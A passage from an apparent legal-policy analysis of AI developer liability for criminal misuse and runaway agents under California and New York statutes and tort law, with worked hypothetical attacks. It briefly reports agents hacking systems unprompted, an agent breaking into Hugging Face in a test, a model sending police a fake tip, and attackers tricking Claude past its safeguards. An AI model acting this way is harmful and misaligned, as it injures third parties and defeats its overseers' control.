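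The bill also covers only hacking, so it would not help the families in the Florida State or Tumbler Ridge cases, or the victims of a nerve agent. It might not cover an attack in which a chatbot only wrote the malware and a person did the rest, since the developer would argue that no agent had hacked anything. Hawley's stated principle is much wider. Krishnan (2026), in *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After ‘Rogue AI’ Incident*, reports that Hawley wants product liability standards for AI developers generally, which his earlier bill with Durbin would provide.

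### The CLAIM Act and Rhode Island's S 358

Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a discussion draft of the Clear Liability for Artificial Intelligence Misconduct (CLAIM) Act on October 7, 2026. The bill would make it easier for third parties to sue developers whose AI agents cause harm, according to *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026). Developers would be strictly liable, meaning they would be responsible even if they had taken reasonable care (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump’s AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*).

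How much deliberate misuse such a rule covers depends on what counts as an agent causing harm. If a user asks an agent to open a savings account and it robs the bank instead, the agent is plainly misbehaving. If a thief orders the robbery and the agent obeys, the agent still does the damage, but the developer would say that the thief caused it. If the final text covers both cases, it will make developers pay for crimes that no reasonable safeguard could have prevented. Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms* reports that the top Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee released a framework for catastrophic AI risks on the same day.

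Rhode Island's S 358, which the legislature did not pass in 2025, would generally not have made developers strictly liable for deliberate misuse. It would have made them strictly liable for injuries to people who were not using the model, if the model caused the injury by doing something that would be a tort or a crime for a human. But this generally applied only if the user neither intended nor could reasonably have foreseen what the model did.

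S 358 would have made developers pay for harm their models caused to third parties when the user did not intend it, even if the developer had been careful. Employers are similarly liable for wrongs their employees commit at work, however carefully they hired them. The bill was meant to protect people like the customer in Australia who lost a place in a fitness class when another person's agent allegedly hacked the booking system. It would have changed almost nothing for deliberate misuse. A man who asks a model to help plan a shooting intends the result, so his victims would have had to rely on ordinary negligence law.

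### The White House's support for liability

The Trump administration also favors liability, but mainly under laws that already exist. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told Congress in September 2026 that the best guarantee of safety was for AI's creators to be "liable for what they build and generate", as Stanciuc quotes him. Eastland (2026) reports in *Trump’s AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* that Bessent and David Sacks think existing liability laws would work better than new rules, and that Trump wants the Justice Department to intervene if models get out of hand.

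The administration also introduced two measures that autumn. On September 29, AI executives signed safety commitments that Trump called "morally binding", according to Roll Call. On October 9, a new White House group called the Super Intelligence Force told companies to disclose incidents involving their models immediately and to "remedy any and all harm". The group had just learned that Anthropic's models had sent a fake tip to police during testing. It did not say what would happen to companies that didn't comply.

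It is doubtful whether the White House means this to cover users' crimes. Bessent's phrase is broad enough to include them, since a model that prints a recipe for a nerve agent has generated that recipe. But Sacks said in May that AI companies should no more be blamed for what criminals do than the maker of Excel should. The autumn statements also followed a series of incidents with runaway AI agents, so they may mean only that a company should pay when its own agents misbehave.

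Relying on existing law works only if that law covers the harm, and several experts doubt that it does. Ben Hayum of the Center for a New American Security told Eastland that it is unsettled whether AI companies must secure their models against contributing to harm, or whether users share responsibility for what they tell models to do. According to Stanciuc, Gabriel Weil, who teaches law at the University of Houston, worries that an agent might do something that would be a crime if a person did it, and that nobody would be liable. Pearson (2026), in the Arizona State Law Journal, would go further and protect users with a "negligence shield". The shield would matter most when an agent exceeds its instructions, and it should not protect anyone who meant to do harm.

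Weil's warning is about runaway agents, where the legal gap is widest. When a person deliberately misuses a model, criminal law applies to that person, and the developer can be liable for negligence. Ohm was fairly optimistic about civil claims. He told the subcommittee that the common law is flexible enough to handle new situations, and that the Federal Trade Commission could act against unfair or deceptive practices.

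The remaining doubts about misuse are more ordinary, but they could still defeat a claim. A court might find that the developer owed strangers no duty, or that a model is not a "product". When Chuck Schumer was majority leader, the Institute for Law & AI told Senate leaders that existing law would "under-deter malicious and criminal misuse of AI". If developers expect courts to put all the blame on the criminal, they have less reason to spend money on preventing misuse.

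Senator Marsha Blackburn's discussion draft from March 2026, the Trump America AI Act, would remove some of that doubt. Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes to AI Liability* (2026) explains that it would put a duty of care on developers and deployers to prevent foreseeable harm. Bessent and Sacks say a new statutory duty of this kind is unnecessary.

### Should developers pay without proof of carelessness?

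Strict liability would make a developer pay for harm a criminal caused with its model, even if the developer had taken reasonable care. Ohm recommended this for serious injuries or deaths connected with AI cyberattacks, and the Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group concerned with catastrophic risks, published model bills in July 2026.

One argument is that developers are best placed to prevent the harm. In its summary of a model product liability bill, the Future of Life Institute (2026) says that developers control the design, training data, testing and safety mechanisms that determine whether a model "helps a terrorist build a bioweapon". It also objects that developers use contracts to push liability onto smaller companies, which can do little to test or fix the model. The argument is broadly right for hosted models, although the person who misuses the model also contributes to the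 harm.

In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), Weil argues on economic grounds that courts should treat training and deploying the most advanced systems as abnormally dangerous. Under negligence, a developer has reason to take the precautions that a court is likely to ask about. If it has to pay for the harm even when it was not negligent, it also has reason to look for precautions that courts don't know about, and to consider whether to release the model at all.

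The usual objection is that making developers pay for other people's crimes would deter useful releases. Suppose a model would earn its developer $200 million, give everyone else $2 billion of benefits that they don't pay for, and help criminals do $300 million of damage despite every reasonable safeguard. Releasing it would leave society $1.9 billion better off, but a strictly liable developer would lose $100 million and so would not release it.

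The result changes if the unpaid benefits are only $50 million. Society loses $50 million from the release, and strict liability rightly discourages it. Under negligence, the release would go ahead unless a court found the release itself careless. So the reply is strongest for general-purpose models with many lawful uses, as Ramakrishnan argued, and weakest for a specialized ability that few honest people need. For example, a model that can design pathogens keeps nearly all its value if the general public can't use that ability.

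The Future of Life Institute (2026), summarizing its strict liability bill, makes a second argument for strict liability, that victims cannot prove negligence when the design and safety decisions are "locked inside a few frontier AI developers' labs". This is a serious problem, but legislators could address it more narrowly. They could require a developer to prove that it took reasonable care, since it has the records. The AI LEAD Act has a milder rule that lets a court infer a defect when the incident is of a kind that ordinarily results from one. Court-ordered disclosure and the audits that Illinois will require also help.

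The institute also wants developers of the most powerful systems to be strictly liable for catastrophic harm, under the rule that applies to other ultrahazardous activities such as blasting. That rule offers limited help to victims of crime. Section 522 of the Restatement (Second) of Torts keeps a blaster strictly liable when a third person's "innocent, negligent or reckless" conduct sets off the harm, but it does not mention intentional conduct.

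Some courts have gone further. In *Yukon Equipment v. Fireman's Fund* (1978), thieves blew up a store of explosives to hide a theft, and the Alaska Supreme Court held the companies responsible for the store strictly liable for the damage. It did not matter that criminals had caused the explosion, because the risk of an explosion was what made storing explosives hazardous. The case is a fairly good comparison for a stolen model that can design pathogens, but a poor one for a general chatbot, because most of what a chatbot does is not hazardous.

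Strict liability would not remove the need to prove causation either. In the nerve agent example, the model accounts for ten of every 30 successful attacks, but nobody may be able to tell which ten. A court that required proof that the model made the difference would then award nothing in any of the cases. If the court instead accepted any substantial contribution, it might make the developer pay for all 30 attacks, three times the harm the model added. Charging the developer a third of the damages in each case would match the added harm on average, but courts rarely divide liability by probability.

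Liability for catastrophes is also limited because a developer cannot pay out more than it owns. Weil proposes allowing punitive damages in smaller cases where the same failure could have caused an uninsurable disaster. If a model helped someone make a toxin that killed two people but could easily have killed thousands, the developer would pay for the risk it had run as well as for the two deaths. This gives the developer a reason to care about disasters that would bankrupt it, but only if a smaller case happens first. Juries would also have to estimate the size of a disaster that never occurred.

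Strict liability seems easier to justify for runaway agents than for deliberate misuse. When an agent breaks into a computer unprompted, its behavior is the whole problem, and the choice is usually between making the company that built or ran it pay and leaving the victim to pay. In deliberate misuse, the model's contribution can range from supplying opening hours to supplying a complete weapon design. Strict liability ignores how careful the developer was, so it would treat a company that tested for months much like one that did no testing. For most misuse, a negligence standard that requires the developer to prove it took care would address the evidence problem while discouraging fewer useful releases. The best candidates for a stricter rule are the few abilities, such as designing pathogens, that could kill thousands if misused and that the public can do without.

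## Three attacks tested against each text

Three invented attacks show how much depends on a few words in the definitions.

- **The bioweapon attack.** A user gets expert-level help from a model with a biological weapon. The attack seriously injures 60 people and kills nobody.
- **The power attack.** A criminal directs a model throughout a cyberattack on a power utility. It does $700 million of damage in one version and $1.2 billion in another.
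- **The theft.** A criminal gives an AI agent one instruction and leaves it alone. It steals $1.1 billion.

The tests assume that each text was in force at the time, and that the model's contribution was material and not available from public sources. They also assume that the developer earns more than $500 million a year and trained the model with more than 10^26 operations, at a cost of $200 million.

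| | SB 1047 (vetoed) | RAISE, June 2025 (signed, then superseded) | SB 53 (enacted) | RAISE as amended (from January 1, 2027) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bioweapon attack, 60 injured | Probably met: "mass casualties" has no number | Not met: fewer than 100 people | Met: more than 50 people | Met: more than 50 people |
| Power attack, $700 million | Met: at least $500 million, critical infrastructure | Not met: under $1 billion, and a human intervened | Not met: under $1 billion, and a human supervised | Not met: under $1 billion, and a human supervised |
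| Power attack, $1.2 billion | Met | Not met: a human intervened | Not met: a human supervised | Not met: a human supervised |
| Theft, $1.1 billion | Met: "limited human oversight" | Probably met, but the clause on intervening human actors might apply | Met: theft with no meaningful supervision | Met: theft with no meaningful supervision |
| Maximum penalty, first violation | $20 million | $10 million | $1 million | $1 million |
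| Maximum penalty, each later violation | $60 million | $30 million | $1 million | $3 million |

SB 53 and the amended RAISE Act define a risk rather than a harm, so "met" in their columns means that the developer had to plan for an attack of that kind and size if it was foreseeable. Illinois's SB 315 would give the same results because it uses the same definition.

### The bioweapon attack

The June 2025 RAISE text excludes this attack solely because of the number of victims, even though its duties were much tougher than those of the two laws that cover the attack.

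The developer might still have violated the June text, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), which banned deployment that would create an unreasonable *risk* of critical harm. An attack that injured 60 people might easily have injured 100, so the Attorney General could have used it as evidence that the release was too risky. The developer would probably also have had to report the attack within 72 hours. Reportable incidents included "unauthorized use of a frontier model" that gave demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm, and using a model to make weapons is normally unauthorized because developers' terms of service forbid it.

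Under SB 1047, the answer would have depended on whether 60 serious injuries from a biological weapon counted as "mass casualties". A court would probably have decided that they did. In ordinary English, casualties include the wounded, so it should not matter that nobody died. A developer could have argued that legislators had something larger in mind, since the bill's other categories started at mass casualties or $500 million of damage. The Attorney General could have invoked the category of "other grave harms", but that would not have helped much, because those harms had to be comparable in severity to the listed ones.

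SB 53 and the amended RAISE Act require the model's help to be "expert-level". If the model had given only the help a competent student could give, the attack would fall outside both laws even if it injured thousands. Under SB 1047 and the June RAISE text, help at any level of expertise was enough if it materially enabled the harm.

### The power attack

Raising the damage from $700 million to $1.2 billion puts it above every dollar threshold but changes none of the results. The larger attack still does not qualify under SB 53 or either version of the RAISE Act because a person directed the model.

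SB 1047 covered both versions because it had a separate category for critical infrastructure. It was enough that the model conducted the attack or gave precise instructions for it, regardless of how closely anyone supervised the model. According to AGORA's copy of the bill, *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024), the $500 million threshold would have risen with inflation from 2026, but it would have had to rise by 40 percent to exclude the smaller attack.

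The utility's location could have mattered more, because SB 1047 defined critical infrastructure as infrastructure whose loss would have a debilitating effect on security, health or safety "in the state". An attack on a Florida utility would not have fit this category unless it had such an effect in California. Otherwise, the Attorney General would have had to rely on "other grave harms".

SB 1047 counted "damage" of any kind, whereas SB 53 counts only "damage to, or loss of, property". The difference matters in a blackout because much of the cost falls on businesses that cannot trade. Suppose an agent blacked out a city, destroying $300 million of equipment and costing businesses $900 million in sales. SB 53 defines property to include intangible property, but a sale that a shop hoped to make is usually not property. Even if no human supervised the agent, the developer would have a good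 argument that the attack falls far short of $1 billion.

### The theft

The theft does $100 million less damage than the larger power attack, but SB 53 and the amended RAISE Act cover it because the criminal let the agent run unsupervised. Both laws list theft among the crimes they cover. Their definition of property also helps the state because it includes intangible property, such as a bank balance.

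The state's case could easily fail, however, because the harm must exceed $1 billion in a single incident. If the agent took $600 million from one bank in March and $500 million from another in June, the developer would argue that these were two incidents, each too small. The state could answer that both thefts came from one instruction. SB 1047 and the June RAISE text had no single-incident rule.

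SB 1047's wording left the developer less room to argue. The bill required at least $500 million of "damage", from conduct that resulted in "property damage, or property loss" among other things. A developer might have argued that stolen money is a loss and not damage, but that argument is weak because there would have been little point in listing property loss if theft could never count.

The June RAISE text is the hardest to apply. Its clause on intervening human actors covered harm that they "inflicted", and it is unclear whether the criminal or the agent inflicted the harm here. If the criminal did, the state would have had to satisfy the clause's three conditions, including that the theft was a "probable" consequence of the developer's activities.

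The Attorney General could have replied that the theft counted as the model's own crime only if there was no meaningful human *intervention*, and that it is odd to call a criminal who did not meaningfully intervene an intervening human actor. The developer would have answered that "intervention" refers to control over the model, while "intervening" refers to causation. Lawyers do use "intervening" in the causal sense, so the clause might have applied. Even then, the state would have had a strong case on the substantial factor condition, because the agent carried out the whole theft.

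### What the developer could have to pay

None of the four texts penalizes a developer just because an attack happened. The state must first prove that the developer broke a duty.

Under SB 1047, this developer's $200 million computing cost gives a penalty of $20 million (10 percent) for a first violation and $60 million (30 percent) for any later one. The calculation used average market prices for cloud computing, so a company could not have lowered its penalty by training its model cheaply on its own chips.

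The violation also had to cause harm or pose an imminent risk, but the harm did not have to be a critical harm. If a developer had released a model with an unreasonable risk of mass casualties, and that violation led to one death, the state could have sought the full $20 million. Whether 60 injuries count as "mass casualties" would therefore have affected which risks the developer had to guard against, but would not have decided whether a penalty was available.

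The June RAISE text allowed penalties for any breach of the duties in § 1421, even if nobody had been hurt. Its caps of $10 million and $30 million match those SB 1047 would have set for a model that cost $100 million to train, the minimum for most models covered by either text. For more expensive models, SB 1047's caps would have been higher.

SB 53 and the amended RAISE Act penalize a large frontier developer that fails to publish or submit a required document, fails to report an incident, makes a prohibited statement or violates its own framework. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) describes New York's fines as "starting at $1 million", but $1 million is the maximum for a first violation. It would take at least 20 violations under SB 53, or eight under the amended RAISE Act, to reach the $20 million that SB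 1047 allowed for a single violation.

Several breaches can occur together. Suppose the developer promised to test its model for help with biological weapons, skipped the test, and knowingly published a false statement that it had done it. After the bioweapon attack, it also failed to report. If a court treated these as three successive violations, the maximums would be

- $3 million under SB 53;
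- $7 million under the amended RAISE Act ($1 million plus two penalties of $3 million);
- $70 million under the June RAISE text ($10 million plus two penalties of $30 million).

SB 1047 might have produced only $20 million in penalties, although its caps for each violation were higher. The skipped test could have led to the injuries, but a false statement or a late report probably would not have caused them. The state could have sought a further penalty if the late report itself posed an imminent threat to public safety, for example because the attacker was still at large.

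SB 53 does not cover the power attack, but a developer could still face a penalty after it. Suppose the developer had promised in its published framework to watch for criminals who direct a model through a cyberattack, and then stopped watching. The state would argue that the developer had failed to follow its own framework. The developer would reply that AGORA's copy of SB 53 defines a framework as protocols for managing *catastrophic* risks, so promises about other risks are not legally part of it. That reading fits the definition, but it would let a company publish a promise in its framework and then ignore it. A cautious company might leave such a promise out.

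### A real test of "meaningful human oversight"

In November 2025 Anthropic disclosed an espionage campaign that falls between the power attack and the theft. Its *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) reports that a group the company believed to be sponsored by the Chinese state used Claude Code against roughly 30 targets and succeeded in a small number of cases. The model did 80 to 90 percent of the work, and people stepped in at perhaps four to six critical decision points in each hacking campaign.

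Anthropic detected the campaign in September 2025, before SB 53 was in force. The company reported no deaths and put no dollar figure on the losses, so we can use the campaign to test only the wording about human involvement. Would an attack run this way count under SB 53 if it caused more than $1 billion in property damage?

The division of work suggests that it would. Anthropic's full report puts the human operators' share at 10 to 20 percent of the total effort. In one of its two examples, the model worked for one to four hours and the operator for two to ten minutes. In the other, the model worked for two to six hours and the operator for five to 20 minutes. If the shorter times in each example go together, and the longer times do too, the operators accounted for only about 3 to 5 percent of the combined time.

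SB 53 excludes an attack if there was any meaningful human oversight, intervention or supervision, and even a few minutes of it can be meaningful. A bank manager who spends ten minutes a day approving five large transfers is still supervising them. The operators in the espionage campaign chose the targets and approved the main steps, so an attack like this probably falls outside SB 53 and the amended RAISE Act, even though the model did most of the work.

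Both sides could quote Anthropic, which described the attack as executed "without substantial human intervention" but also described the operators as having "strategic supervisory roles". The Attorney General's best argument would be that the definition applies to the model's "conduct", and that the model worked for hours at a time with nobody checking it. A court might accept this for damage the model did between approvals without any operator's approval. The argument is less convincing for steps an operator had just authorized.

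Under SB 1047, human oversight had only to be "limited", and four to six decisions in a campaign would almost certainly qualify. Under the June RAISE text, the approvals would probably count as meaningful intervention and exclude the attack. If the thief in the $1.1 billion case only watched the agent, a developer could argue that this was meaningful oversight under SB 53. It would have been much harder to call it intervention under the June text, which did not mention oversight or supervision.

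None of the texts specifies how many decisions are too many, and a developer cannot know before release how closely users will supervise a model. If an agent can do 80 to 90 percent of an attack with a handful of approvals, a sensible developer should expect that some user will soon try it without them. In 2025, a developer could have answered that the model was not yet reliable enough, since Anthropic reported that Claude sometimes invented results and called this an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks. That answer is much weaker after July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test. KQED reported that Hugging Face's chief executive found it "mind-blowing that all of this happened autonomously". The exclusion of supervised hacking may therefore make little difference to what developers of highly capable agents have to plan for.

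The difference is larger for what the developer has to report, because by the time a report is due, it is clear that a person was in charge. Anthropic reported that the attackers in the espionage campaign tricked Claude into bypassing its safeguards. That might well have been reportable within 72 hours under SB 1047, which covered critical failures of technical controls that demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that Scott Wiener thinks Newsom should have chosen that bill over the narrower SB 53.

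The changes that OpenAI requested in August 2026 would not clearly close this gap. The company wants SB 53 to require monitoring for serious incidents while developers are training and evaluating new models (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*), but a criminal would usually use a model after its release. Newsom's executive order of September 18 could go further, since it gave state agencies until November 16 to develop recommendations on expanded incident reporting (Moses, 2026, *California State Politics AI Safety Overview*). To cover the power attack, legislators would have to require reports of cyberattacks that a person directs, or remove the words about human supervision from the definition of catastrophic risk.

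## Whether the statutes displace the superseding-cause defence

None of the California or New York texts abolishes the superseding-cause defence. If victims of an attack sue a developer for negligence, the developer can still argue that the attacker's crime relieves it of liability. But the acts may make that argument harder to win, because they require developers to think in advance about the crimes other people might commit with their models.

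### What the savings clauses preserve

SB 1047, SB 53 and both versions of the RAISE Act have nearly the same savings clause. Under section 5(c) of SB 53, as printed in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), the act's duties are cumulative with duties under other law and "do not limit any rights or remedies under existing law". When New York legislators rewrote the RAISE Act in 2026, they moved the clause from § 1423 to § 1424 and barely changed it.

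| Text | Savings clause | Private suits under the act | What it says about defenses |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 (vetoed) | § 22608 | None for victims; employees could seek an injunction over retaliation, § 22607(b) | Other laws still apply, § 22606(e) |
| SB 53 (enacted) | § 5(c) | None for victims; employees may sue over retaliation | Nothing on claims over misuse |
| RAISE, June 2025 (signed, then superseded) | § 1423 | Expressly none, § 1422(2) | Other laws still apply, § 1422(4); developer may blame someone else, § 1422(3) |
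| RAISE as amended (from January 1, 2027) | § 1424 | Expressly none, § 1427(2) | Developer may blame someone else, § 1427(3) |

Without a savings clause, a developer could argue that legislators meant the RAISE Act to be the only law on catastrophic misuse, with the Attorney General as its only enforcer. New York's highest court rejected a similar argument in *Assured Guaranty v. J.P. Morgan* (2011). Only the Attorney General can enforce the Martin Act, the state's securities fraud statute, and J.P. Morgan argued that this barred common-law claims over badly managed investments. The court held that private plaintiffs cannot bring claims that depend entirely on the Martin Act, but it let these claims proceed because they would exist without it. A negligence suit over a dangerous model would also exist without the RAISE Act, and the savings clause in § 1424 leaves no serious doubt that the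 act allows such a suit.

The savings clauses do not mention defences. Superseding cause is not a remedy, since remedies go to plaintiffs, and it is not obviously a "right" either. A developer could argue that it is a right but hardly needs to, because the clauses preserve the negligence claim as it already existed, and that claim has always failed when an unforeseeable crime superseded the defendant's carelessness. Courts in both states are also reluctant to find that legislators changed the common law without saying so.

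Legislatures have changed the rules on causation expressly when they wanted to. In *Vesely v. Sager* (1971), the California Supreme Court held that a bar owner who served a drunk customer could be liable to someone the customer then injured on the road. The legislature overturned that rule in 1978, declaring that drinking the alcohol, rather than serving it, is the proximate cause of such injuries. New York's rule favors the victim, as section 11-101 of its General Obligations Law lets injured people sue a seller who unlawfully "caused or contributed to" the drinker's intoxication. SB 53 and the amended RAISE Act contain no provision of either kind.

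### Using a violation to prove carelessness

Suppose a large developer promises in its published framework to test whether each new model can help someone make chemical weapons, but skips the test for one model. A terrorist uses that model to make a nerve agent and kills 60 people in California. The victims' families sue the developer for negligence.

People injured by third-party misuse cannot sue under SB 53 itself, because it provides for private suits only by employees who suffer retaliation for reporting dangers or violations. California courts will not infer a right to sue unless legislators clearly intended one, as the state's Supreme Court confirmed in *Lu v. Hawaiian Gardens Casino* (2010).

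The families can, however, try to use the violation as proof of carelessness in an ordinary negligence suit. Section 669 of California's Evidence Code, the state's version of negligence per se, presumes that a defendant was careless if

- it violated a statute, ordinance or regulation;
- the violation proximately caused the death or injury;
- the harm came from the kind of event that the law aimed to prevent;
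- the victim was one of the people whom the law aimed to protect.

The defendant can rebut the presumption by showing that it did what a sensible person who wanted to obey the law would have done.

It matters little that only the state can enforce the duty to follow a framework, because the court in *Vesely* applied the presumption to a criminal statute against serving drunk customers that gave victims no right to sue. A bigger obstacle is that section 669 does not create a duty of care. In *California Service Station Association v. American Home Assurance* (1998), a Court of Appeal held that the presumption helps only a plaintiff who already has a viable negligence claim. The families therefore still have to persuade the judge that the developer owed a duty of care to people who had never used its model.

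The violation is easy to show, because SB 53 requires a large developer to comply with its own framework. The parties would argue mostly about what the act aims to prevent. The developer would say that legislators wanted to inform the public. It would point to the act's name, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, and to finding (p), which declares an intent "to create more transparency". The families would answer that transparency about nerve agents is a means of preventing harm. They would cite the act's definition of a framework as protocols to "manage, assess, and mitigate" catastrophic risks, and finding (m), which links incident reports to public safety. The families seem to be right about the duty to follow the framework, but their case would be much weaker if the developer had only published its framework late.

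*Randi W. v. Muroc Joint Unified School District* (1997) shows how narrowly a court can read a reporting law. Several school districts had recommended a former employee without mentioning complaints of sexual misconduct, and a student at his next school alleged that he molested her. She argued that the districts had broken the law on reporting child abuse. The California Supreme Court refused to apply the presumption of negligence because that law protected children in the districts' own care, not every child the man might later meet. A developer that illegally failed to report one attack would cite *Randi W.* if victims of a later attack sued. The victims could reply that SB 53 protects the public at large.

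The court did let the student sue over the recommendations, since misleading praise for such a man had created a foreseeable risk of physical harm. A developer that published false assurances about its model might owe a similar duty. But the new school had relied on the recommendations when it hired him, so the families would have to show that someone similarly relied on the developer's assurances, perhaps a cloud company that agreed to distribute the model because of them.

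In New York, violating a state statute that imposes a specific duty is ordinarily negligence in itself (negligence per se), whereas violating a local ordinance is only evidence of negligence, as the Court of Appeals explained in *Elliott v. City of New York* (2001). A violation of the RAISE Act would therefore seem more useful to victims than the town ordinance was in *Derdiarian*. But the developer has an objection in New York that it lacks in California. The New York State Senate's text of the amended act provides that nothing in the article may "establish, authorize or create a private right of action", and the developer would argue that negligence per se amounts to such a right. Federal judges applying New York law have accepted similar arguments in data breach lawsuits. The families could reply that negligence per se is part of the "existing law" that § 1424 preserves. A judge might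 well compromise by letting the jury consider the violation as evidence of negligence, but not as conclusive.

### Broken promises and kept ones

Even without a presumption, a developer's broken safety promise can be persuasive evidence of negligence. The California Supreme Court held in *Dillenbeck v. City of Los Angeles* (1968) that jurors may consider an organization's own safety rules when deciding how much care was reasonable. A developer that told the public it would test for chemical weapons, and then did not, will struggle to convince a jury that a careful company would have skipped the test.

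New York is more cautious. Under *Gilson v. Metropolitan Opera* (2005), breaking an internal rule is not evidence of negligence if the rule demanded more than reasonable care. If a developer promised three rounds of outside testing when reasonable care required only one, and then did two, it could use *Gilson* to keep evidence of the missing round from the jury. The families would answer that a framework is more than an internal rule, since the RAISE Act requires the company to follow it. A judge may still hesitate to count every broken promise as negligence, because that would make the companies with the strictest frameworks the easiest to sue.

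The acts also help victims by creating records. Under SB 53, a developer may redact its published documents but must keep what it removed for five years. Incident reports are exempt from the public records laws in both states, but that exemption does not in itself stop a court from ordering the developer to hand over its own copy. Victims will find it harder to use what the developer does after the attack. If it tightens its framework, it must publish the change, but section 1151 of California's Evidence Code generally bars plaintiffs from using later precautions to prove earlier negligence.

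A developer's compliance with a safety statute is ordinarily some evidence of care, but a jury can still find that a reasonable company would have done more. Courts occasionally treat the statutory standard as sufficient. In *Ramirez v. Plough* (1993), a mother who read only Spanish gave her child aspirin that carried an English warning. The California Supreme Court held that the manufacturer did not have to warn in other languages, because legislators and regulators had required only English and were better placed to set the rule. A developer could cite *Ramirez*, but SB 53 sets no minimum standard for a court to adopt, so a developer that followed a weak framework has shown only that it met its own weak commitments.

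Both acts do deem a developer compliant with the state's incident-reporting rules in one situation, when it follows a federal reporting standard that state officials have designated. Deemed compliance would defeat a negligence per se claim over a late report, but it would not excuse a careless release. A developer that chooses the federal standard and then fails to meet it violates the state act, so victims could try to base a negligence per se claim on that failure too.

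### What the families still have to prove about causation

The presumption in section 669 does not extend to causation. It applies only if the violation proximately caused the death, so the developer can argue that the terrorist's crime was a superseding cause before the presumption takes effect. New York law also separates negligence from causation. In *Martin v. Herzog* (1920), a man died in a collision while driving a buggy without lights. Judge Benjamin Cardozo treated the missing lights as negligence but warned against confusing negligence with the question of whether it had contributed to the crash.

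The families therefore have to show that the skipped test would probably have prevented the attack. Suppose there is a 90 percent chance that the test would have revealed the model's ability to help with nerve agents, an 80 percent chance that the company would then have added a safeguard, and a 70 percent chance that the safeguard would have stopped this terrorist. Multiplying these gives a 50.4 percent chance that the test would have prevented the attack, barely more likely than not. If the safeguard had only a 60 percent chance of stopping him, the result falls to 43 percent and the families should lose on this theory.

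Plaintiffs might do better to argue that the release itself was careless and use the test the developer skipped only as evidence. They would no longer have to guess what the developer would have done with the results. The developer would still argue that the terrorist could have got the same help elsewhere.

If the families prove factual cause, the developer can still plead superseding cause. If that defence fails, the developer does not necessarily owe all the damages. In *Weidenfeller v. Star and Garter* (1991), the jury assigned 75 percent of the fault for an assault outside a bar to the attacker and 20 percent to the bar. California law lets a victim collect all economic losses from any one defendant but limits each defendant's liability for pain and suffering to its own share of the fault. If a survivor of the nerve agent attack has $2 million in medical costs and lost earnings and $8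 million in damages for pain, a developer that is 10 percent at fault owes $2.8 million of the $10 million.

New York has a broadly similar rule, with exceptions, for defendants who bear no more than half the fault. In *Chianese v. Meier* (2002), its highest court let negligent building owners share fault with the man who attacked a tenant. The developer's right under § 1427(3) to blame someone else makes more sense as a way of reducing its share of the fault than as a complete defence.

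### The case for indirect displacement

The families' best argument is that a large frontier developer can no longer plausibly tell a jury that it could not have foreseen the misuse of its model. SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk covers help with chemical weapons, and finding (j) warns of malicious uses. The developer must also describe on its website how it checks its models for abilities that could be used in these ways.

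The families could also cite section 449 of the Restatement, which defeats the defense when the risk of the crime is what made the conduct negligent. A New York traffic law shows that a safety statute can defeat the defense in this way without mentioning it. New York courts used to hold that a driver who left a key in the car was not responsible for a thief's bad driving, because the theft broke the chain of causation. Section 1210 of the Vehicle and Traffic Law now requires drivers to lock the ignition and remove the key. It does not mention causation, but the courts concluded that a theft no longer broke the chain, because thieves were one of the dangers the legislature had in mind.

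This precedent fits SB 1047 and the June 2025 RAISE text very well, because both would have made developers take precautions against misuse. But Newsom vetoed SB 1047, and New York replaced the June text. SB 53 is less like the ignition law, because it requires a developer to describe its precautions in a framework and then follow them. If a developer promises that its model will refuse to help with nerve agents, then releases it without training it to refuse, the case is close to a breach of the ignition law. But a developer that promises almost nothing has not neglected any precaution that the act required.

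Families suing in New York would also have less statutory language to quote. The amended RAISE Act copies most of California's findings, but its version of finding (j) ends with the statement that advanced systems "could have capabilities that pose catastrophic risks" and omits California's references to malicious uses, hacking and biological attacks. The Act's definition of catastrophic risk matters more than this omission, and it still covers help with weapons.

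### The developer's reply

The developer would first argue that it owed the victims no duty of care, because foreseeing a crime does not always oblige a company to prevent it. In *Hamilton v. Beretta* (2001), relatives of people killed with illegal handguns sued the manufacturers for distributing guns carelessly. New York's highest court held that the manufacturers owed them no duty of care. The court reasoned that foreseeability could determine how far an existing duty extended but could not create one, and that a long chain of dealers and buyers separated the manufacturers from the killers. A developer would argue that SB 53 and the RAISE Act do not create a duty either, because legislators defined catastrophic risk to tell companies what to write about, not to make them answerable to everyone a criminal might hurt.

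*Hamilton* is a serious obstacle for victims in New York, especially if the developer published the model's weights and then lost contact with its users. It is less persuasive for a hosted model, because the company's own computers answer the terrorist's questions, with no dealer in between.

California's cases about stolen vehicles are more helpful to victims. In *Richards v. Stanley* (1954), the state's Supreme Court held that a driver who left her key in the car owed no duty to a person the thief injured. San Francisco had an ordinance against leaving keys in cars, but it barred its own use in civil suits. In *Richardson v. Ham* (1955), young men who had been drinking started an unlocked bulldozer and could not stop it. It rolled off a mesa and injured several people. The court held that the owners could be liable because a bulldozer is so dangerous in the wrong hands. A model that writes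 good emails resembles the car, but one that its developer knows can guide a novice through making a nerve agent is more like the bulldozer. Unlike the San Francisco ordinance, SB 53 has no provision barring its use in civil suits.

The developer can also reply that foreseeing a class of crime is not the same as foreseeing the particular crime. In California, that argument will rarely work for an attack of the kind SB 53 describes, because the jury instruction concerns the type of act. It is more useful when the attack falls outside SB 53's definition. For example, SB 53 does not help the families of the two people killed at Florida State University show foreseeability, because its definition does not cover an attack by a person with a gun. They would have to rely on what OpenAI knew from its own tests and monitoring.

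Leaving a crime out of the definition, as SB 53 does with supervised hacking, does not show that legislators thought it unforeseeable, though a developer might go further and argue that it does. Legislators were deciding what companies had to plan for, and they warned of AI-enabled hacking in finding (j) anyway.

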